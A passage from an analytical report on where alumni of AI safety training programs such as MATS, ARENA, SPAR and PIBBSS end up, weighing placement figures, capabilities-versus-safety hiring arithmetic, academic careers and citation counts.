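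The ARENA bootcamp is much more open about its data. It surveys all participants before the first day and again on the last. At the end of its sixth round, in October 2025, ARENA found that 4 of the 27 participants had confirmed offers for full-time technical safety jobs starting within four months. At least two others were in hiring processes, and 23 people were applying for such jobs or planned to. After the seventh round, in February 2026, ARENA reported that 4 of 29 were in hiring processes and nearly all the others were applying or planned to. One already worked on alignment part time and didn't want to go full time. Neither report includes a later follow-up, so they cover participants' plans on the last day but include little about where they ended up.

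In 2026, Kairos, which runs SPAR, reviewed the records of all its programs and identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for likely cases, and staff checked each one by hand. They counted only people at organizations that Kairos considers committed to the mission, which it describes as "a relatively high bar". According to a Kairos job advertisement, its main programs have trained more than 1,000 people, so the 80 would be about 8 percent. Kairos doesn't calculate a share, and it doesn't separate SPAR from its other programs, such as the one for organizers of university groups.

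The founder of the ML4Good bootcamps wrote in mid-2026 that about 150 of some 400 alumni (38 percent) now work in the field, but told readers to discount the figure because it came from the program's founder. Some of these alumni are at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Others are at MATS, so the count includes people who are still in training.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

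Only one of these programs, AI Safety Camp, has had a detailed assessment by another organization. Its organizers commissioned *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) from Arb Research, a consultancy. The assessment is more careful than the programs' own reports but not entirely independent. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the organizers commented on the text before publication. Gavin Leech, whom the assessment presents as a typical researcher produced by the camp, co-founded Arb.

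Arb Research surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Seventeen of the 24 (71 percent) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. Because people with strong feelings about the camp are more likely to reply, Arb also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey.

The second method measured publications instead of jobs. Arb found that 67 of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety, counting LessWrong posts, and 48 had a publication. Excluding the camp project and any follow-up to it, 21 people had published in the area only after the camp. Arb left out 13 of them because they had earlier research experience in AI or a related field. The remaining 8, or 7.9 percent of the 101, had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

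From this and the survey, Arb estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. It gave this estimate a 70 percent chance of being right. Sam Holton, who led the work, had expected to find almost no one whose path had really changed. The estimate depends on guesses about what each person would have done without the camp, and it doesn't measure the same thing as the 90 percent at LASR Labs. By the looser standard that most programs use, the camp's share is the 71 percent from the survey, a figure based on very few people.

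### Programs without a placement share

Pivotal, ERA and PIBBSS name employers of their alumni but publish no overall share. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) lists destinations for Pivotal's 129 alumni, including the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's fellowship. Others have started doctorates at universities such as Oxford and Stanford, and a few have founded organizations.

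Pivotal has reported its extension rate with two different denominators. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025), the call for the early 2026 round, reported that about 70 percent of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions. *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, Pivotal's notice for Harvard students about the same round, reported that 70 percent of the fellows who applied for an extension had received one. If only half of a cohort applied, the second figure would mean that 35 percent of fellows continued.

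ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 alumni out of more than 200 fellows. Four are at GovAI, three are at the UK AI Security Institute and two are at RAND. None are at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But ERA chose these people because they work on risks from frontier AI, so the list can't show how common such work is among alumni. The list is also out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at GovAI while a longer profile on the same page describes Dennis as working on AI governance at Microsoft.

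PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, usually takes people at PhD level or above, and its 2024 fellowship had twelve participants. PIBBSS describes what several of them did next. For example, Agustin Martinez Suñé received a postdoc offer, and Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to AI safety. PIBBSS doesn't give overall counts of these outcomes for the group, and it keeps the full version of its report for funders.

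The table compares the programs. A blank cell means the program publishes nothing on that point. The column for months since the program is almost empty because only ARENA says exactly when it counted people.

| Program | Year of figures | People counted | People trained | Months since the program | Share in AI safety | Main destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 2026 | | | | 90% | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, PhD programs |
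| Astra, first cohort | 2026 | | | | Over 80% | Frontier companies, Redwood Research, METR, government institutes |
| AI Safety Camp | 2024 | 24 | About 249 | | 71%, including side projects | Redwood Research, Apollo Research, OpenAI |
| ML4Good | 2026 | About 400 | About 400 | | 38% | EU AI Office, UK AI Security Institute, MATS |
| ARENA, sixth round | 2025 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 15% with a job offer | |
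| ARENA, seventh round | 2026 | 29 | 29 | 0 | | |
| SPAR and other Kairos programs | 2026 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | | About 8% | |
| Pivotal | 2026 | | 129 | | | UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, PhD programs |
| ERA | | 27 | Over 200 | | | GovAI, UK AI Security Institute, RAND |
| PIBBSS, 2024 cohort | 2024 | | 12 | | | University research |

### Why the shares differ so much

Much of the gap between 8 and 90 percent comes from the career stage at which people join. A program that selects people who are ready for a job will place more of them, even if it teaches them nothing. ARENA's participants finish with new technical skills, and many then apply to a research fellowship. ARENA lists MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among the places its alumni have gone. Seven of the 27 people in its sixth round were full-time undergraduate or master's students. LASR Labs, by contrast, recruits people who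 want to join a technical safety team within the next year.

Growth makes this worse for the early programs. SPAR is about five times as large as when Kairos took it over, and a single recent round had more than 400 people, which could be as much as two fifths of everyone Kairos has trained. Many of them had finished only months before the count. Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth at SPAR, take five to nine months to start doing useful work, where it used to expect one to three years. Everyone else presumably takes longer, so the 8 percent should rise if Kairos counts the same people again in a year or two.

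Some participants already had a job or a university place when they arrived, and a placement share doesn't separate them from people who changed careers. Three members of ARENA's seventh round were already AI safety researchers, and the sixth round's count of confirmed offers included offers to continue in a safety job. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, used the PIBBSS fellowship to move into the mathematics of how neural networks learn. He may go on to supervise doctoral students in AI safety, which would be a large effect for one summer, but a count of employers would miss the change because he has the same job as before. A program can also make the opposite error and take credit for a doctoral student who was already working on AI safety.

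Programs also differ in how much they help participants find jobs. Astra has what Constellation calls a talent mobilization team, which helps fellows move into full-time roles after the program, and it gives money and practical support to fellows who start their own organizations. Astra takes place in an office that gets more than 300 visits a week from experts in the field. ARENA offers career talks and conversations with former participants during its last week, but no comparable placement service. PIBBSS said it needed to provide more structured support after the fellowship.

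Placement teams probably help, but it is unclear from the figures how much, because the programs with the most support also tend to choose people who are closer to being hired. Astra, for example, encourages applicants to name a referee from the Constellation network if they can. An applicant with such a referee already knows someone in the field and might have found a job through that person anyway.

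The rules for counting may matter as much as any of this. ML4Good and Kairos both work mainly with people near the start of their careers, but ML4Good's share is almost five times as high. ML4Good counts people in further training, while Kairos counts only full-time staff at organizations that meet its standard. ML4Good's 150 would be smaller under Kairos's rule, but too little has been published to work out by how much. The share at LASR Labs might also fall, since the rule would probably exclude doctoral students.

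Adding the programs' results together would also be a mistake, because it would count some people more than once. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute who went through ML4Good, ARENA and Pivotal counts as a success for all three. A fifth of the people in Clay's dataset have done more than one fellowship, and their profiles often leave out short courses, so the number of distinct people in safety jobs must be well below the sum of what the programs report.

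Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database that would hold information about program participants and job applicants across many organizations, with their consent. Kairos hopes to use it to track what the programs achieve, and several organizations in the United States are trying it out. People will be able to opt out at any time, and those who have left AI safety have the least reason to stay in.

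## How many alumni join frontier AI companies, and what do they do there?

No program has published a count of its alumni on the safety teams of frontier AI companies. The available figures suggest that fewer than 40% of alumni work on those teams. Roughly 5–10% seem to have other jobs at the same companies or to be building more capable AI elsewhere.

Placement reports often combine safety work, other jobs at frontier AI companies, and capabilities work. Safety teams study how to make models behave as intended and test them for dangerous abilities. Other teams train new models, sell them or keep the company's computers running. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, and people do it at start-ups and universities as well as at frontier companies.

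| Kind of work | Best figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Under 40% of people from nine fellowships | An upper limit; nobody has published a count |
| Other teams at frontier companies | About 4.5% of the same people | May include safety staff whose profiles name no team |
| Capabilities work at any employer | 1.4% of MATS respondents in 2024; roughly 10% of MATS alumni in 2026 | Few replies in 2024; the 2026 share is worked out from a ratio |

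In Clay's LinkedIn data, about 520 of 647 people worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Fewer than 260 people, or 40 percent of the 647, therefore worked for other safety employers, including company safety teams, government and universities. That 40 percent is an upper limit for company safety teams, and their actual share must be well below it.

The data from MATS can't narrow this down, because the 2024 survey and the later count of alumni at named employers both mix companies with nonprofits. The survey doesn't cleanly separate safety from capabilities work either, since some alumni on company safety teams selected both, according to MATS.

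*Anthropic Talent Report*, a recruiter's analysis from January 2026, traces where 61 research engineers at Anthropic in London had worked before. Five of them (8 percent) had come from MATS, the same number as from Meta and more than from OpenAI, Amazon or Stripe. Only Google had supplied more, with nine. Five is a lot for a training program that had fewer than 500 alumni at the time. But the recruiter was selling a service, and a research engineer can work on almost anything, so the count is better evidence that Anthropic hires MATS alumni than that it hires them to work on safety.

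### Alumni outside the safety teams

Clay estimates that 4.5 percent of alumni, or around 30 people, work on other teams at frontier companies. Clay left out only those who were "explicitly" on a safety team, and many profiles give only a job title, so some of the 30 may work on safety. Others may have jobs in policy or sales that have little to do with making models more capable.

The share is probably higher among people with technical training, since fellows from the governance and journalism programs are unlikely to build models. If all 30 came from the technical programs, they would be about 7 percent of the 434 people in those programs.

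The lowest figure for capabilities work at any employer is 1.4 percent, or one person, from MATS's 2024 survey. MATS first reported that five of 72 respondents, or 7 percent, were working or interning on AI capabilities. It then excluded two who had not finished the program before the winter of 2023–24, and so fell outside the survey, and two who first replied in September 2024, too late for the main results. MATS also reported the share with the two late replies included, which is three of 74, or 4.1 percent, but considered it misleading because it left out several other alumni who had replied just as late.

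MATS also published how the three people described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another worked on "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and it is central to capabilities work. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety, which few people would call capabilities work.

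In a 2026 online discussion about whether training programs speed up AI, Kidd wrote that MATS's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. The 2024 survey had implied a ratio of 35 to 1 among people with jobs or internships. Kidd did not give the number of people or explain how MATS had sorted them, but MATS's other totals allow an estimate. If 240 of the roughly 300 alumni who finished before 2025 work in safety, then 30, or 10 percent, work on capabilities. MATS's newer total of 335 in safety out of 446 gives about 42, or 9 percent.

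These numbers fit with Kidd's other statement, on The Cognitive Revolution, that 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety and 98 percent are employed, which leaves 18 percent with jobs outside safety. If the 8 to 1 ratio holds, a little over half of that 18 percent would be doing capabilities work.

The 10 percent figure is more believable than the 1.4 percent, though less well documented, because career records can include people who did not answer the survey. Kidd also had no motive to make the ratio look worse. The 10 percent figure is still compatible with Clay's lower figure, because Clay counted only people at frontier companies, and alumni can do capabilities work at smaller ones.

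### Hiring from 2024 to 2026

At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, mentors assessed 56 scholars and thought 41 percent (23 people) could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company. They thought 77 percent could write a first-author paper for a top conference, so they evidently considered the job offer much harder to get.

For the extension that followed in spring 2024, MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier company and had done so, which makes the 41 percent look optimistic. At least one fellow who had aimed for a company was out of work five months after the extension ended.

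These results conflict less than they seem to. The mentors were judging ability, and a capable person can still fail to get a job when there are few openings. Anyone who received an offer straight after the main program didn't need an extension, so the extension group lacked some of the people most likely to be hired. Only half of the extension fellows replied. Companies were also hiring some alumni that year. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

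By the start of 2026 there were many more openings. Kidd told the podcast that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, while FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling. Kidd suggested that a junior software engineer at a frontier company could expect around $350,000 a year, while a research scientist at FAR AI earned between $100,000 and $170,000. METR, another nonprofit, paid more than $300,000 for most roles. Kidd gave these figures from memory, but the pay gap between the companies and some of the nonprofits appears large.

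Frontier companies' faster growth may affect where alumni work more than pay does. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd writes that these companies have grown two- to threefold a year, while AI safety grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back young organizations. If that continues, a larger share of alumni will join companies even if their preferences stay the same, because that's where the new jobs are. There is no year-by-year count of alumni hired by companies to test this.

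The jobs are still hard to get, even though there are more openings. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI may have 10 to 20 people reporting to them and that one at Anthropic had 18. Managers with that many reports can't spend much time training beginners, and they want new staff who will soon be able to lead others.

### Why research jobs are easier to reach than implementation jobs

In late 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. MATS describes the findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviews explain much about which company jobs fellows can get.

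Safety work at frontier companies divides into research and implementation. Researchers test new ideas, such as a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Implementers put those ideas into the product. They have to reduce harmful answers, for example, without making the model worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right. A change that helps with one of these often hurts another.

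Nobody can practice implementation work outside a frontier company, because it depends on the company's own systems. It also requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. The companies therefore fill these jobs mostly with engineers they already employ. Fellowship alumni have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they have expertise in an area such as evaluating language models or are strongly committed to the company's mission.

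Employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the judgment of a colleague who has. A fellowship lets a mentor observe someone for months, which an interview can't. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 respondents credited a reference from their mentor and 24 credited professional connections. Some employers told Teichman that three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

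People often join an AI company to influence the systems it releases. But if alumni mostly get research jobs, their ideas reach the product through engineers who didn't come through these programs and may never have studied AI safety. The companies do learn from the alumni, but a research job probably gives them less control over a released model than one would expect from the job title.

The interviewees also expected AI tools to cut demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Beginners tend to accept badly designed code from these tools that experienced engineers would notice. Fellows hoping to start as junior research engineers may find fewer openings even as safety teams grow. MATS suggested having fellows work on a large shared codebase to learn some of the skills that companies now teach only to their own staff.

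### The companies' own fellowships

Frontier companies have started to train newcomers themselves. When Anthropic announced its Fellows Program, it didn't promise anyone a job but noted that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. In its January 2026 call for the cohorts starting that May and July, it explicitly looked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic" and reported that over 40 percent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer.

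Anthropic has worded this result in three ways. In a notice for the same two cohorts, it wrote that over 40 percent of the first cohort had "subsequently joined" the company, a stronger claim than receiving an offer. In a later listing, it wrote that 25 to 50 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* repeats that range. The range probably reflects differences between cohorts, with the first near the top, though even 25 percent is a high rate for one employer.

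Anthropic's fellows work on safety research for four months and are expected to produce something public, such as a paper. They receive $3,850 a week, about 2.4 times the MATS stipend, although MATS also covers housing. Kidd put the acceptance rate at around 2 percent, lower than at MATS. Anthropic's pay and job prospects make its program a strong rival to MATS for the same applicants.

Anthropic's fellowship also relies on the community's organizations. Constellation handles the applications and runs the Berkeley workspace. Ethan Perez and Nina Panickssery, both on Anthropic's list of possible mentors, have also mentored at MATS. Some people, including Pivotal alumni, do a community fellowship before Anthropic's. Applicants who need a visa may be limited to community programs, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows. MATS extension fellows have been able to get visas for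 up to six months of independent research in London.

Anthropic's program has since broadened. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the round starting in January 2027 offers tracks in machine learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning (training models through rewards), alongside safety, security, and economics and policy. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes the aim as fostering "AI research and engineering talent", whereas Anthropic's January call referred to AI safety research. A future hiring rate for the whole program will therefore include both safety researchers and people who make models faster or more capable. Becoming an Anthropic fellow no longer means that a MATS or ARENA alumnus is doing safety work.

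OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, so it has no results yet. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, and they can work at Constellation. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems, and the announcement does not mention jobs afterwards. The fellowship is more like a community fellowship with OpenAI's money and mentors than a hiring program.

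### How many capabilities researchers does one safety researcher offset?

Critics worry that the programs find talented people, teach them about advanced AI, and send some of them to the companies building it. In May 2023, MATS responded with a rough estimate that having one additional typical MATS scholar work on safety was worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. It argued that easy progress was still more available in safety, and that most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation, which MATS considered pointless. It added that most scholars were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have gone into AI anyway.

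In the 2026 discussion, Kidd raised the exchange rate to about 100, while allowing that 10 "isn't crazy". The arithmetic is simple. Let *n* be the number of capabilities researchers whose harm one safety researcher offsets. For every capabilities researcher that MATS produces, it produces eight safety researchers, so the program does more good than harm if

8 × *n* > 1, or *n* > 1/8.

If one safety researcher offsets five capabilities researchers (*n* = 5), eight safety researchers offset 40, and MATS has produced one capabilities researcher. If *n* is 100, they offset 800. The program would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Almost anyone could therefore use a rough estimate of *n* and reach the same conclusion.

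The 8 to 1 ratio undercuts one part of MATS's 2023 argument, that the program was "very unlikely" to produce even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort. Thirty people from the first six cohorts is an average of five, at the top of that range. MATS underestimated how often this would happen, although five per cohort is still well within what the exchange rate allows.

A larger weakness is that *n* describes typical researchers, and the known cases aren't typical. Two of the three people in the 2024 survey worked on pretraining at a leading AI company. If a researcher there speeds up AI as much as 20 ordinary capabilities researchers, an *n* of 10 falls to one half. The program still comes out ahead, but at four times the break-even value instead of 80 times.

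Founders are an even harder case, because no ratio of ordinary jobs captures the effect of one person who starts a frontier AI company. Some critics argue that early field-building helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies are counted, field-building has probably done serious net harm so far. Defenders reply that anyone who blames the field for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI disasters. They add that so much ordinary money and talent now flows into AI that a training program can no longer speed up AI development much. The second reply seems strong for programs in 2026, but it doesn't settle the argument about the past.

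A simpler defense is that a program can lower the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers even if half its alumni go into capabilities. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But this helps only if the balance matters more than the speed of AI progress. Someone who thinks the world needs more time will care about the extra 500 capabilities researchers regardless of the ratio.

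Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that many recent hires at the larger safety employers, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding or joining organizations that bring new people into the field. Coefficient Giving funds such organizations, so Bergal is partly arguing for more of the work it funds.

### Safety work that also speeds up capabilities

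The calculation so far leaves out any effect safety researchers have on capabilities, but Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed RLHF to make models do what people want, but it also made the models useful enough to sell, helped set off the boom that began with ChatGPT, and drew far more money into building stronger models.

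Kidd was unsure whether RLHF had been a mistake. Kidd said the idea was already in circulation and somebody else would soon have developed it. The safety field was also so small then that an extra year or two would have made little difference, and it grew partly because ChatGPT made people pay attention.

This side effect can be added to the arithmetic. If each safety researcher also speeds up capabilities as much as *k* capabilities researchers do, the condition becomes

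8 × *n* > 1 + 8 × *k*, or *n* > *k* + 1/8.

If a safety researcher speeds up capabilities exactly as much as a full-time capabilities researcher, *k* is 1 and *n* has to be above 1.125. The lowest value MATS has used, 5, is well above that. If safety researchers at companies tend to produce things like RLHF, *k* could be 5 or more. At a *k* of 5, an *n* of 5 is no longer enough, but an *n* of 10 or 100 is. With *k* at 1, the side effect of safety work accounts for eight ninths of the total harm, much more than the one capabilities researcher in nine.

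A deeper form of the objection is that *n* itself could be close to zero. Some critics distinguish methods that keep today's models well behaved from methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. The first kind makes current products more reliable and so easier to sell. If those methods then fail on stronger systems, they will have sped up progress but added little lasting safety. This can't be determined from MATS's ratio, because it depends on which research will still work on those systems.

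Defenders of company safety teams reply that whoever builds the most powerful AI will need excellent alignment researchers, and that some research requires direct access to the strongest models. Kidd agreed that certain topics require such access, such as how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but said that researchers can do excellent work on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, with freely available models. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of the presentations at the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, so for about half of that cohort, the need for access was a weak reason to join a company. Anthropic's own fellows also mainly use open models and public tools.

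Another way to judge the jobs is by their incentives. On this view, programs do harm by sending people to places that reward building stronger AI, and good by sending them to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. A safety team at Anthropic is hard to classify, because the company earns money from more capable models and decides whether to renew the team's projects. If a quarter of the jobs that MATS counts as safety work belong with those that reward building stronger AI, the ratio falls from 8:1 to 6:3, or 2:1.

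## How many go into universities, and does their research reach outside readers?

Perhaps a fifth of alumni are at universities. That estimate is based on very few people, and many of them were students before they joined a program. Alumni research seems to have a wider reach, since alumni publish at mainstream conferences as well as on LessWrong, and MATS counts more than 19,000 citations to their work. The share of those citations from outside the AI safety community is unknown.

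### Old students and new ones

The closest thing to a count of academics comes from MATS's follow-up with its spring 2024 extension fellows. Four of the 18 who replied (22 percent) were in PhD programs. Half didn't reply, so the share among all 36 could be from 11 to 61 percent. MATS wrote in one place that these people had "transitioned to academia", but where it compared fellows' plans with results, it described them as "entering or continuing" a PhD, so some of the four may have gone back to a degree they started before MATS.

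One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey was a first-year student at Oxford, who must have started there after the main program because everyone surveyed had taken part by the summer of 2023. Another was "back" at Imperial College, in a PhD already under way. MATS noted that many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work, but gave no number for either group.

The difference matters because many fellows are already graduate students when they arrive. Suppose 50 of 100 fellows start as doctoral students, 25 of them return to their degrees and 25 leave for other work, and 5 of the other fellows begin a PhD. Universities would have lost 25 people and gained 5, but a count of alumni would put 30 percent at universities, which could be mistaken for a healthy flow into academia.

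MATS names four academic groups that alumni have joined: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, and Mila in Montreal. The first two exist to work on alignment, so joining them keeps alumni closer to the community than joining an ordinary computer science department would. Mila is a large institute that works on all kinds of AI, but alumni there may also be in a safety group. ERA, for example, lists Jesse Richardson under "Safe AI for Humanity (Mila)". Of the 27 alumni ERA names, only Richardson and Carson Ezell, who is at Harvard, are at universities or academic institutes.

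The MATS home page features 13 alumni and lists none of them at a university. Johannes Treutlein began a PhD at Berkeley after MATS and had moved to Anthropic by 2024. Marius Hobbhahn did a PhD in machine learning before joining MATS in the winter of 2022–23, and now runs Apollo Research. Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* found that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, while 20 percent stayed in academia. In 2011 the two shares were almost equal, at about 41 percent each. The split may have changed since 2022, but a program whose PhD graduates mostly went to companies would have been typical of the field.

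This base rate isn't directly comparable to the 22 percent from the extension, because it covers people who have just finished a doctorate, while the extension figure covers people still doing one. Only 20 percent of the respondents to the 2024 survey (about 14 people) had a PhD, and MATS did not report separately where they worked. A fair comparison would need data on the first jobs of alumni who finished a doctorate after the program, and there may not be many such alumni yet.

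AI safety has also become an ordinary research subject at university AI labs. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR, 2026) lists it among its new PhD graduates' topics, next to robotics, computer vision and healthcare, and includes faculty and postdoctoral positions among the jobs these graduates are going to. A student can now train in AI safety at such a lab without first joining a community program, which was much harder when the programs began.

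Alumni who do return to a university sometimes change it. One respondent to the 2024 survey said they had got more people at their university interested in alignment, and that their adviser was about to teach a safety course. Another said that leaving for MATS to do something unrelated to their PhD had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

### Researchers from other disciplines

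PIBBSS comes closest to being designed to connect the community with academia. The organization, now called PrincInt, looks for people who study intelligent behavior in nature or society, and gives neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems, economics and political theory as examples. Each fellow spends three months in London working with an AI safety mentor on a project that combines the fellow's own field with alignment. The 2026 fellowship paid $4,000 a month plus housing support.

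By early 2025, about 50 people had been through the fellowship, from doctoral students halfway through their degrees to professors. In a funding appeal on Manifund, PIBBSS said it brings in senior people by guiding them to safety problems that fit their expertise and introducing them to the community. Many theorists have never trained a large model, so it also pairs them with machine learning engineers. PIBBSS hopes the senior people will lead new lines of research, which would also ease the shortage of mentors.

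PIBBSS has not published what share of its fellows return to their disciplines. It lists academia, safety labs, the UK AI Security Institute and independent research among their destinations. Several of its best-known participants never left academia. Gabriel Weil is still a law professor at Touro University and has argued for using tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Fernando Rosas, who has published more than 125 journal articles, kept a lectureship at the University of Sussex while PIBBSS supported his move into AI safety.

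Others left academia. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist with a PhD from Caltech, was a researcher at Stanford and came to PIBBSS from outside the alignment community. He then founded Simplex, a safety research organization, and was due to mentor newcomers to the field through MATS.

Someone who stays in a discipline may do more to connect it with alignment research than someone who leaves. Weil can publish where lawyers will read the argument, and the news site Vox also covered the work. A paper on learning social norms that began in the 2023 fellowship appeared at AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents, and one from the 2022 fellowship appeared at CogSci, the main annual conference of cognitive science. Shai's first big result succeeded with a different audience, the readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. According to PIBBSS, it was the most upvoted research post of 2024 on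 those sites, and it was also under review at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

Ideas have also moved from universities into AI safety. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who advises PIBBSS, recruited the mathematician Dan Murfet to the field, and PIBBSS credits this with starting developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's abilities form during training. Jesse Hoogland, a MATS alumnus, helped organize the conferences that turned it into a research agenda and now heads Timaeus, a nonprofit pursuing it. Liokumovich, the Toronto professor, worked on the same area at PIBBSS and planned to direct students toward it, which would bring the agenda back into a mathematics department.

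### From forum posts to conference papers

In the 2024 MATS survey, 68 percent of respondents (about 49 people) had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common type, at 45 percent. Anyone can read LessWrong for free, and a post can appear months before a paper would. But no reviewers from outside the field check it first, and researchers who don't follow the forum are unlikely to see it. One respondent wanted their results to connect with other people's work, not merely to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion".

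Conference papers are more common in later evidence. When MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, 68 of the 106 people in the analysis reported a publication, and 35 (33 percent) had a paper at a top conference. These totals are calculated from the percentages MATS gives for each cohort. The true share is probably lower, given who tends to answer the survey. Conference papers are, however, easier to classify than employers.

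Seven of the ten members of the winter 2023–24 cohort who answered the 2025 survey had a paper at a top conference, though not necessarily as first author. This roughly fits the mentors' estimate that 77 percent of the cohort could write a first-author paper for one. The share was lower in the spring 2024 extension. MATS reported that 75 percent of the 36 extension fellows had published something, but it described the 57 percent with an accepted conference paper in two ways, as a share of those who had published and as a share of the whole group. The first would be about 15 fellows and the second 20 or 21.

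MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026, uses the program's own record of papers, so it does not depend on who answers a survey. It assigns each fellow to the latest program or extension they took part in.

| Main program | Published, no extension | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
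| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | |

The last cohort's 14 percent publication rate means little because the cohort had barely finished. In the four earlier programs, 75 percent of extension fellows had published, compared with 59 percent of other fellows. Extra time to finish a paper and the selection of fellows for extensions must each account for some of the gap. Most fellows eventually produce something that MATS records as a publication, which most master's students do not.

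Some alumni research has clearly impressed people outside the community. Nina Panickssery's MATS paper on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2024 at ACL, the leading conference on computational linguistics. Treutlein published a follow-up to a MATS project at UAI, a long-established conference on reasoning under uncertainty. Reviewers at such conferences come from the whole research field. These are two of the program's best cases, however, so they don't show how often alumni research reaches outside readers.

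### What 19,000 citations can show

In September 2026, MATS reported more than 220 publications by its fellows, with over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. This means that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each, but there aren't 60 with at least 60. A program's h-index rises as more people join, so it can't be compared with an individual scientist's.

It does give some idea of how the citations are spread. An h-index of 59 means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each and that no other paper has more than 59. If MATS has exactly 220 papers, the remaining 161 can have at most

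161 × 59 = 9,499 citations.

The top 59 papers must then have at least 9,501 of the 19,000 citations, an average of at least 161 each. So about a quarter of the papers account for at least half of the citations, and the typical alumni paper has far fewer readers than you would expect from the total.

The totals have also grown surprisingly fast. In its call for the summer 2026 program, MATS reported more than 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. In less than a year, the number of papers rose by about half and the number of citations by about 160 percent. For the h-index to rise from 37 to 59, at least 22 papers that had 37 or fewer citations, or weren't on the list, had to reach 59. AI research is growing quickly, and some papers may have quickly gained many citations. But MATS may also have added older papers it had missed or changed its source of citation counts.

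The May 2026 analysis makes a change in counting look more likely. Its average citation counts for each cohort from winter 2023–24 onward imply a total of at most about 6,800, with some papers counted once for every fellow who worked on them. Unless the later cohorts' citations multiplied over the summer, most of the 19,000 would have to come from fellows in the first four programs. Those fellows have had the longest to collect citations, but there were only about 157 of them.

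Even an accurate citation total doesn't show who is citing the work. MATS says its fellows helped develop research agendas such as the use of sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. New fellows carry out many of the later projects on such an agenda, and those projects cite the earlier ones. A paper could therefore collect a hundred citations without any readers outside the community, and these would add as much to the total and to the h-index as a hundred citations from university groups that have never heard of MATS.

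The size of the citation count doesn't show whether the research reaches outside readers either. A recent count found 2,874 papers dealing purely with safety at major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. If each cited seven alumni papers, safety papers alone would account for more than 20,000 citations. To find the share from outside the community, someone would have to sort the citing papers' authors into MATS alumni and mentors, other members of the community, and everyone else. This would be manageable because MATS already has the list of papers.

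### Who writes papers together

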